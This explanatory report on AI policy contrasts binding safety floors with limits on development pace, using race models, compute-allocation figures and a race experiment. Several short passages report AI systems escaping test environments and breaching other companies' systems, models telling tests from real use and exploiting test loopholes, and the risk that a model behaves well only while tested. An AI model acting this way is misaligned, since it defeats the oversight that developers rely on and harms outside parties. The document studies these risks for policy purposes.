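# Safety floors and limits on pace in binding AI law

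## What is the difference between a safety floor and a limit on pace?

Laws on advanced AI can regulate how safely frontier developers work or how fast they advance. *Frontier developers*, often called labs, are the few companies that train the most capable AI models. A *safety floor* is a binding minimum of safety practice that every covered developer must meet. A company that meets it may advance as quickly as it can. A *limit on pace* is a binding rule that restricts how fast capabilities advance, through a cap, a pause, or a halt triggered by a sign of danger. Road law uses both kinds of rule, since a car that passes its brake inspection must still obey the speed limit.

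Both definitions depend on the word "binding". A company's own safety policy, or a pledge several companies sign, can have the same content as a law, but a company can drop either without penalty.

### What developers do with their computing power

Most of the proposed rules act on computing power, or *compute*, which includes the specialized chips that train and run AI models and the data centers and electricity behind them. The economist Li Gan, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), sorts a developer's compute into three uses. The first is serving customers, or inference, in which the model answers questions, writes code and does other paid work. The second is capability research, which trains stronger models and tests better methods. The third is safety research, which aims to make models less likely to cause harm. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026)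 lists alignment (getting models to pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing as safety research.

Capability research, safety research and serving customers all use the same chips, so a rule that raises one share has to lower another. For illustration, Gan assumes that a developer at full speed uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. The *research share* is the fraction of a developer's compute used to make models more capable, which is 50 percent here.

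The actual split of compute varies by company and year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips and spending, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. By 2025 the company divided its compute roughly evenly between the two, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). For Anthropic in 2025, Epoch AI estimates $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for inference. None of these figures separates safety research from capability research. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that regulators would also struggle to separate them, because most research is probably a mixture of the two and the company knows far more about it than regulators do.

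AI models now do part of the capability research that produces their successors, which is why several proposals would restrict compute for that research but not for other uses.

### Safety floors, from weakest to strongest

The lightest floor is a *disclosure duty*. The developer must publish or report information such as its safety policy, test results or accidents, but does not have to meet a set standard. A company with a thin safety policy can comply by publishing it. Any pressure to improve the policy then comes from the customers, journalists, investors and officials who read it.

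A *required process* is a set of steps that the law requires the developer to carry out, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before release or keeping a team that monitors how models behave inside the company. The developer still judges its own results.

An *outside audit* takes some of that judgment away from the developer. Independent examiners get access to records, staff or models. They may check only that the developer followed its own procedures, or they may also ask whether the procedures work. The difference matters because a company can follow a weak procedure perfectly. A June 2026 discussion draft for a US federal law, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has one section on transparency and another on audits by independent verification organizations.

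Companies can commit to much the same measures in agreements that have no legal force. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it commits each company to internal controls, an internal team to make sure they work, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It sets no penalties, so it is not a safety floor, though the signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

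The strongest floor is a *performance standard*, which fixes a result and leaves the method to the developer. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight hour. For AI, the AI Futures Project offers as an example a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future) per company per month. The group concedes that this ceiling is enormously high, and doubts that companies could easily meet even that. Regulators have no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the risk, so they would have to rely on estimates by outside assessors.

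### Limits on pace

A *compute cap* limits the computing power that a developer may use for a training run or for AI research as a whole. Minimum requirements for other uses can have the same effect. The AI Futures Project suggests that developers use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose code and results they publish. The second requirement resembles a safety floor, but together the two leave at most 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of what Gan assumes for a developer at full speed. The group also suggests allowing only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, to help with AI research.

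A *temporary pause* stops all capability work for a time. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, as Gan (2026) recalls in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. To make a pause binding, the AI Futures Project would require companies to spend all their compute on serving customers, leaving none for training. It notes that this rule would still let companies stockpile AI-generated data for later training and make existing models cheaper to run.

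A *conditional halt* stops development or release when a stated danger sign appears, until the developer meets a stated condition. OpenAI has imposed something similar on itself. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a locked test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced the company to pause its model training. If a law required the halt, the company would not decide when to stop or on what terms to restart.

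Limits on pace are harder to rank by strength than safety floors. A conditional halt has little effect unless the danger sign that triggers it appears, but then it has no end date, so it may turn out milder than a six-month pause or much harsher. One borderline case is the Future of Life Institute's proposal for a mandatory government review before release, with power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk to national security. That power alone would keep a model off the market but would not stop the company from training it further or using it internally.

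### One training run under four rules

Suppose a developer trained its last model with 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and plans to use 10²⁷ for the next, ten times as many. The run needs a fifth of the company's present chips for three months. (For scale, Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, is between 1 and 5 times 10²⁵.)

Under a disclosure duty, the developer publishes its safety policy and, depending on the law, gives notice of the training run or a summary of its test results. It must report bad results, but it may still train the model at full size, start without delay and release the model whatever the results.

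An audit rule lets outsiders check how the developer guards the model during training, which tests it runs, and whether it follows its own policy. The developer has to give them access to its systems and, if the law gives the findings any force, fix the problems they find. It still chooses how large the training run is and when it happens. A slow audit might delay the release by some weeks, but that would be a side effect of the rule.

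Under a compute cap of 3 × 10²⁶ operations per run, the developer has to shrink the run to less than a third of its planned size. The cap doesn't require a safety test, so a careless company can comply as easily as a careful one. The developer can also use the chips it saves for other R&D, which can account for most of a company's R&D compute spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest paid for experiments, data generation and unreleased models. Even the compute for a single run can be hard to count. A large model can generate training data for a smaller one, and Epoch AI sees no obvious answer to whether the smaller model's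 total should include the compute that trained the larger one.

A cap on the research share would cover all of that activity. If the developer may use only 5 percent of its chips for capability research, the planned run takes a year instead of three months, with nothing left over for experiments. If its chip stock doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the run takes about seven and a half months.

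A conditional halt lets the training run begin on the planned day at full size. The developer must test the model during training for whatever sign the law names. One candidate, which the AI Futures Project mentions among the events companies should plan for, is a model trying to gain unmonitored access to the company's data center. If the tests find no such sign, training finishes on schedule. If they find it in the fifth week, training stops until, for example, outside assessors accept that the developer has found and removed the cause. The halt works only if the tests detect the sign, so a model that behaves well only while engineers are testing it will never trigger the halt.

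### Careful companies in a fast field

A safety floor addresses whether each developer is careful, while a limit on pace addresses how fast the whole field moves compared with how fast anyone learns to test and control what it builds. People often confuse these two questions. Outsiders can answer the first one company by company, as the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) does with grades. Its summer edition gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Even if all three earned better grades, the field could still be moving too fast for testing and control to keep up.

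Events in 2025 show how companies can meet a safety floor without limiting their pace. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with experts nominated by more than 30 countries, counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks that year for managing the risks of more capable models. Several companies also added safeguards before releasing a new model because their tests could not rule out that it would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This was careful conduct by the standard of the day. Over the same period, the report finds, reliable testing before release became harder. More models could tell a test from real use, and more of them exploited loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. A company could therefore run every test in its framework, report the results honestly, and still have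 less reason to trust them than a year before.

This evidence is limited because a published framework does not prove that the company followed it, and most of these commitments were voluntary. A supporter of safety floors could fairly answer that the standard at the time was too low and that a law should raise it. That answer works for requirements that someone knows how to measure. If a law demands more than that, developers have to wait until testing methods improve, and the safety floor also starts to limit pace.

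### How the distinction reached politics in 2026

For years, calls to slow AI development came mostly from skeptics, academics and opponents of local data centers. In 2026 they started coming from inside the companies, a change Axios traces to a series of disclosures. On April 7 Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found and exploited security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. On June 4 the company called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing development and said that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed its agents' escape on July 21. A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking Washington to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing down. By early August Meta had become the third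 major developer, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. A safety floor would require this kind of testing.

Legislators then took up the distinction. On September 3, the lead sponsors of the frontier safety laws in New York, California and Illinois called on developers to agree immediately on a pacing framework that third parties could verify. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) wrote that coordinated pacing was "likely the only" kind of mechanism capable of preventing a catastrophe, but that they did not see it as a replacement for state, federal or international action.

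The White House Accord came less than four weeks later and included controls and audits but no limit on pace. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing down, also signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

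## Which failures can a race between AI developers cause?

The controls and audits in the White House Accord target carelessness. Critics of racing also worry about carelessness, but much of what they fear could happen even if every company were careful.

A race can lead developers to cut testing short. Suppose two companies expect to finish equally powerful models within a month of each other, and each needs six weeks to test its model properly. One company cuts its tests to two weeks so that it can release first, and the other then shortens its tests too.

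Even if both companies run every test, some danger remains, because nobody can test for everything, and faster development adds to it. If one company loses control of its model, the harm also falls on its rival and the public, but the company counts only its own loss when it decides how fast to go. The *hazard externality* is the part of the danger from one developer's speed that falls on everyone else. A factory that pays nothing for the smoke it sends over a town has the same incentive to ignore harm to others.

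Developers also hurry because the first company with a much stronger model may permanently win customers and investors from its rivals. Even a company that took full account of the danger it created would gain by beating its rival. This competition, called the *contest* here, rewards speed whatever the safety standard.

Finally, the whole field may advance faster than people can test and control AI systems, and faster than governments can write rules and train inspectors. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing toward artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work) would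 also make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a country racing others to develop AI could lose the race or trigger a war, as in past arms races, and that humanity could lose control of AI. They expect a race between the United States and China to weaken both safety regulation and safety practice.

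These failures overlap in practice, since a company that cuts its tests is often chasing the prize. They are worth separating because a law can correct one without correcting the others.

### A race in which teams skimp

In the standard model of an AI race, developers skimp on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out this model in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A journal version followed in 2016.

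In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. Lowering safety by 0.1 therefore raises a team's score as much as gaining 0.1 in capability. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is random, between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability decides most races and cutting safety gains a team little, but when μ is small, a slight cut in safety can decide the winner.

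In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the cut gains the team εes/μ.
- In the races it would have won anyway, a fraction 1/n of the total, it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cut costs the team ε/n.

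Teams keep cutting safety until the gain from cutting further equals the loss, which happens at s = μ/(en). If the formula gives more than 1, they choose total safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing only its own choice.

With two teams, enmity e = 1 and μ = 1, each team settles on a safety level of s = 0.5, and the probability of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. Halving the enmity lowers the probability to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

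Knowing more about rivals makes the outcome worse. Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety below s − Δ, so its payoff from winning is at most about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The two are equal when s = Δ/e, so Δ/e is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to challenge it. A narrower lead therefore makes the winner less safe. In the two-team example, knowing each other's capabilities raises the probability of disaster from 50 to 67 percent.

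In this model, disasters happen only when teams skimp on safety. A team with total safety (s = 1) never causes one, however quickly it works. The model also has no timeline, so it can't show teams developing AI faster than people come to understand it. If a law could hold every team at total safety, the danger would disappear and the most capable team would win. The model is therefore a good argument for safety floors among people who believe that total safety is achievable with enough sacrifice, but it is of little use to those who think that nobody yet knows how to be safe.

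In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off.

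### A race among careful companies

Developers in Gan's model cannot skimp on safety, because each one keeps safety research at a fixed 5 percent of its compute and chooses only its research share.

The model covers the *takeoff period*, the time between AI that automates coding and AI that surpasses top human experts at nearly every task. Using an AI system creates some danger every month, and training a stronger one, whose properties nobody knows yet, creates more with each gain in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers both dangers. In Gan's calibration, a year of this research cuts the danger at every later level of capability to about 36 percent of what it would have been.

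Time matters because progress accelerates. At full speed, a developer takes about 15 months to get halfway and only 3 more to finish, and Gan places three quarters of the total danger in the second half. Danger here means cumulative hazard, a monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time. A rate of 1 percent a month for a year gives about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Slowing down lets safety knowledge build up before the second half, but it also adds months of exposure to the models already in use. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the *value of a month*.

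A catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake. If there is no catastrophe, every developer keeps a valuable business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize. Arriving early improves a developer's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, because customers can switch later.

Now consider a developer deciding whether to accept one more month of delay. There are N developers, and each one's models carry 1/N of the industry's danger. If this developer waits alone, the total danger therefore falls by only 1/N of the value of a month. Waiting costs it r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also costs κ(N − 1)π/N in lost prospects of winning. Here κ measures how strongly the odds depend on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition. A racing developer accepts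 the month only if the value of a month is at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan uses three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. The total is 8.25 percent, which Gan rounds to 8.3, and it has three parts:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25 percent. The industry would count this cost even if it acted as one company.
- The hazard externality adds 0.50 percent, because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates.
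- The contest adds 7.5 percent (0.075 × 2 × 0.5).

If developers decided together, they would accept any month of delay worth more than 0.25 percent, because one of them would win the prize whenever they arrived. When they race each other, they turn down months of delay worth up to 33 times as much.

These inputs are unmeasured, illustrative assumptions. The 18-month takeoff, the three companies and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan assumed the discount rate and the size of the prize, then worked backwards to find the κ that makes racing developers choose a 50 percent research share. The 7.5 percent attributed to the contest is therefore what remains after the other two parts are accounted for. That figure doesn't require an extreme market, though. With κ at 0.075, a developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a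 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with a third if all three are level.

Small changes to the inputs change the results a lot. If the contest were half as decisive, developers would choose a research share of 8 percent. If it were twice as decisive, they would choose 95 percent, the most that the fixed safety share allows. With two developers the research share would be 11 percent, and with four it would be 95 percent. The direction of these results is more reliable than the exact numbers.

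### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In the model, racing leads to catastrophe with a probability of 75 percent, compared with about 6 percent if the developers chose one research share together. Gan asks how much of this 69-point gap is due to the contest, and the answer depends on which factor one removes first.

If a lottery awards the prize, speed no longer helps anyone win it. Each developer still ignores two thirds of the danger it creates but has little reason to hurry. The research share drops to 0.33 percent and the probability of catastrophe to 12 percent, so by this reckoning the contest accounts for 91 percent of the gap. If each developer instead first has to count all the danger from its own research while still competing for the prize, the probability drops to 33 percent. Removing the contest after that closes only the remaining 39 percent of the gap.

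The answers differ because the two forces multiply each other. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives every private gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the danger. Because neither force accounts for a fixed share of the effect, Gan also averages the results from the two orders and repeats the calculation for a lower level of danger.

| Share of the gap due to the contest | 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed | 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed |
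|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower level, a month of delay removes less danger, so a smaller reward is enough to make developers race. A month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent at a 50 percent research share, and discounting and the hazard externality supply 0.75 of that. In this case, the externality explains more of the gap on average than the contest does.

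In this model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, developers would exceed a 50 percent research share even without a contest for the prize, because they discount the future and ignore most of the danger. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, although these estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff and so should be lower than the model's figure. Anyone who finds them plausible has reason to doubt that the prize is the main cause of the race. Even so, companies that never cut their safety work would still race in the model.

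*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the first developer to reach AGI gains decisive military and economic dominance. In an ordinary technology race, a company can wait and learn from the leader's mistakes, but waiting offers no protection if the leader's mistake would ruin everyone. Each racer then faces the same danger whether it races or waits, so only the fear of coming second affects its decision. In Gan's model, developers do respond to danger, because each can reduce it a little by slowing down.

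### When rivals hold back without a law

In Gan's model, each developer chooses one research share for the whole takeoff, so it cannot react to its rivals as real companies can. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms that watch each other would slow to a safe pace without government intervention.

Each firm continuously chooses how fast to advance its capability, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g, which is below 1. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Before a disaster, each firm's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β. *Pacing* means that both firms advance together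 at speed g.

The outcome depends on how the danger of racing, measured as a single hazard rate, compares with the growth that a firm gives up by slowing down:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing together pays both firms more than pacing together. No agreement to pace forever can last.
- Above (1 − g)α, a firm does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never does. Pacing can last, and a permanent race can't.
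- In between, either can last. Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, so the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A firm with a small lead considers slowing until its rival catches up. If the rival will then keep to the safe pace too, slowing is more profitable than racing. If the rival will race regardless, slowing earns the leader 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit rate and racing at once earns 0.3448, so the leader races. Whether these firms race therefore depends on what each expects of the other, and fear of starting a race can keep both at the safe pace.

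Firms race when the danger is low and hold back when it is high. They count only their own lost profits, so they may race even when the public would find the danger intolerable. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the threshold then give up less growth.

Hidden capabilities make restraint harder. Suppose a company keeps a new model internal for a time L before selling it, and its rival learns of the model only then. If both firms are holding to a fraction g of full speed, one that secretly moves to full speed builds a lead of L(1 − g) before the other can respond. With a delay of six months and g at one half, the lead is three months of full-speed progress, which the rival can't recover by racing. Pacing fails at low hazard and can last at high hazard, whatever the delay. At intermediate hazard, it lasts only if the delay is short enough.

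Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose only once. A leader who learns that a rival is close behind can use this only to decide how much safety to give up. When firms can respond to each other, the same knowledge lets a firm slow down without fearing that a rival will surprise it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest placing outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, inside companies to track models not yet on sale.

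### What players do in a simulated race

Some evidence also comes from an experiment with people. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) paired online participants as rival companies in a technology race. Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe development also earned more in that round. Two safe players earned 1 unit each, and two unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won 100 units, worth £2.

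Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the version. Leaving out the first round, players chose unsafe development an average of 64, 56 and 56 percent of the time in the three versions.

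Both of the researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a 90 percent maximum were no more cautious than players facing a 60 percent maximum, and a player's taste for gambles, measured in a separate task, did not predict unsafe choices. The findings about rivalry come from analyses the researchers chose after seeing those results. In the main analysis, the odds of an unsafe choice roughly doubled if the rival had just made one. Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often. When both players had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step a player was ahead cut the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter.

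The effect of falling behind is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for each player's opening move (p = 0.048), and not significant when it doesn't (p = 0.11). It disappeared among players who had just chosen unsafe development themselves. There is stronger evidence that players respond to a rival's unsafe move, but that result also becomes borderline (p = 0.057) in a model that gives each pair its own baseline. Other kinds of player may behave differently. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) found that frontier language models playing a version of the game adopted more extreme policies than people did.

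If companies behave like these players, skimping on safety would spread from one company to the next, and companies that are behind would be the most tempted. The experiment can't show how much of the unsafe play was due to competition, though, because every player had a rival and unsafe development paid more in each round regardless of the race. It also did not test the hazard externality, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk.

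## Does the race slow when every developer must meet a safety floor?

A safety floor helps careful companies mainly by holding their rivals to the same rules. Without one, a company that tests thoroughly pays for the tests and may also lose the market to a rival that skips them. When every company has to test, the tests still cost money, but running them doesn't put any company at a disadvantage.

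### How a floor stops skimping

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth $100 billion. If both test their models fully, or both skimp on testing, each has an even chance of winning. If only one skimps, it finishes sooner and wins 80 percent of the time. Skimping also makes an accident more likely, and an accident would hurt both companies. Each company that skimps adds $15 billion to its own expected losses and $15 billion to its rival's. The table gives one company's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

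| | Rival tests fully | Rival skimps |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests fully | 50 | 5 |
| Company skimps | 65 | 20 |

Each company earns $15 billion more by skimping, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skimp and expect $20 billion each, when they could have had $50 billion each if neither skimped.

A floor changes this if the expected penalty for skimping exceeds $15 billion. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the fine has to exceed $30 billion. Both companies then test fully and both are better off, so they may want the law themselves. In a UChicago Harris summary of his work on AI races (2026), the economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita argues that companies may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to give up safety to keep pace.

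A floor could also stop unsafe development from spreading by preventing the first unsafe choice. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their rival had.

Now suppose that both companies obey the floor, but each can still speed up by moving chips from serving customers to capability research. The payoffs are the same as before, with speeding up in place of skimping and holding back in place of testing fully. A company that speeds up alone wins 80 percent of the time, and each decision to speed up costs each company $15 billion, because stronger models arrive before anyone understands them. Both companies speed up and expect $20 billion each, without breaking the law.

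The race model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out this second choice, so its teams can compete only by cutting safety, which makes a floor look better. In its example with two bitter enemies, a safety floor of 0.8 would lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 20 percent.

### Raising the safety share for everyone

In Gan's model, by contrast, developers can choose only their speed. Gan raises the fixed 5 percent safety share for every developer and recalculates the race. The last column shows the chance of catastrophe if the developers also had to use the same research share, set to maximize their joint profits.

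| Safety research | Capability research chosen by racing developers | Left for customers | Chance of catastrophe, racing | Chance of catastrophe, common research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 31.1% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

The higher floor lowers the probability of catastrophe by 21 percentage points, which would be a large gain for any single law. But even with five times as much safety research, the race is about 13 times as likely to end in catastrophe as it would be under a common research share.

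Diminishing returns explain some of this. Gan assumes that half of all safety learning happens without any dedicated compute, and that the other half grows with the square root of the compute spent on it. Raising the safety share from 5 to 25 percent therefore makes safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast.

Gan's formulas imply that a 25 percent safety share would have lowered the chance of catastrophe to about 46 percent if developers had kept capability research at 50 percent of their chips. Instead, they raise it to 75 percent, which undoes about a quarter of that improvement. They stop there only because they have no chips left.

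### Why safer developers race faster

In the model, a racing developer accepts another month of delay only if that month is worth at least 8.3 percent. A floor on safety work does not change the number of developers or the prize, so this threshold stays the same.

Delay has less benefit if later models are already less dangerous, because a month spent learning to control them removes less danger. At a research share of 50 percent, the benefit falls below 8.3 percent, so developers speed up until it reaches that level again. Similarly, drivers with better brakes may follow the car ahead more closely.

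Gan also tests what happens if safety research becomes more productive while its share of compute stays at 5 percent. The baseline in this table is the productivity Gan assumes in the rest of the model.

| Productivity of safety research | Capability research chosen by racing developers | Chance of catastrophe if research stayed at 50% | Chance of catastrophe, racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 95% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
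| Baseline | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 × baseline | 61.3% | 63.0% | 66.1% |
| 1.5 × baseline | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% |
| 2 × baseline | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% |

Above the baseline, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. A 25 percent rise in productivity would lower the chance of catastrophe by 12 percentage points if nobody reacted, but developers speed up and it falls by only 9. Developers who set a common research share together would also raise it, from 0.06 to 0.22 percent, because they would see less reason to wait. Their risk would still fall from 5.8 to 4.9 percent.

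The top row shows the opposite effect. When safety research is unproductive, waiting gains little, and developers put every available chip into capability research. Raising productivity from three quarters of the baseline to the baseline slows them from 95 to 50 percent. Better safety research lets developers learn more from a month of delay, but it also leaves less danger for that learning to remove. In Gan's calibration, these two effects nearly balance at the baseline. That baseline comes from the AI Futures Project's judgment of how much a strict safety regime would help, and nobody has measured it. If safety research is less productive than Gan assumes, a law that improved it could slow the race.

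In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, whether a floor slows the race depends on what the floor improves. In their example, the hazard is 0.9, within the range from 0.5 to 1 where the two firms may either race or keep to the safe pace.

If a floor halves the hazard of racing from 0.9 to 0.45, firms that were holding back have too little to fear from racing, and no agreement to hold back forever can last. If the floor instead speeds up safety progress from 0.5 to 0.6 of full speed, racing forever stops being an equilibrium at any hazard above 0.8, so the firms in the example would slow down. A law can therefore encourage racing by limiting the damage from recklessness, or discourage it by helping safety research advance.

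### What this implies for the White House Accord

Gan applies these results to the accord, under which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In the model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each developer is still free to choose its own research share and gains as much as before by raising it. The share therefore stays at 50 percent.

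The audits could still reduce the danger by making companies do more safety work or do it better. Judging by Gan's two tables above, though, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6 percent even if the audits raised every company's safety share to 25 percent, which the accord doesn't ask for. Gan argues that turning the commitments into law would make them binding but would still let each developer set its own speed.

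This conclusion is partly built into the model, because Gan treats an audit only as extra safety research. Real auditors could find that an AI system is deceiving its developers, and the board committee that the accord requires could then stop the project. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure monitoring or oversight, so it can't show how well they would work. It does show that audits that find nothing alarming give companies no reason to slow down.

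### Earlier work on offsetting

Economists call this response *risk compensation*, meaning that people take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Robert Trager, a scholar of AI governance, and several co-authors applied the idea to AI races in a 2022 working paper. That December, in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) introduced an interactive version by asking whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI.

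Safety improvements don't always reduce risk, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. A safety breakthrough lets a company build an equally capable system with less risk, or a more capable one with the same risk. Competition pushes companies toward the more capable system and can wipe out the whole benefit. Companies that already build the most capable systems they can are the exception. They can't respond by building more capable ones, so every safety improvement reduces risk. Small improvements are therefore least reliable among moderately careful companies, which can still become less careful. The developers in Gan's model reach a similar limit when they have no chips left to move into research.

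*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) found that, in several of its scenarios, rewarding developers for following safety measures kept their choices safe but also sped up development.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines how the price of compute affects safety. Its model centers on the *safety tax*, the extra cost of making an AI system safe compared with deploying an equally capable unsafe one. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance, which helps it win, and safety, which makes disaster less likely. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

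Suppose compute becomes cheaper and every developer buys four times as much for both purposes. If both have square-root returns, performance doubles, and the extra safety work alone would double the odds of avoiding disaster. But the more powerful system is also harder to make safe, which divides those odds by 2 to the power θ:

- With θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41 percent.
- With θ = 1.5, they fall by 29 percent, although every developer spends the same fraction of its compute on safety as before.

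Jensen and colleagues studied prices and subsidies rather than floors, and they checked their claims by computing many cases, not by proving them. Their formula still points to a weakness in any floor that sets safety work as a percentage of compute. If safety gets harder quickly enough, the same percentage provides less protection each time companies expand, so a law would have to raise the percentage regularly just to keep the danger constant.

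Evidence from outside AI that riskier behavior offsets safety gains is thin and comes mostly from individuals. Modeling Cooperation notes that riskier behavior usually reduces the benefit of seat belts and bicycle helmets without eliminating it. It gives no figures, and drivers and cyclists, unlike AI developers, are seldom competing for a prize.

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han comes closer because its players were racing. They took slightly more risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 10 percent than when it was 60 percent, but the increase was far too small to cancel the benefit of the lower danger. The players were competing for £2, so the result is weak evidence of how companies competing for a market would behave.

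### What the model leaves out

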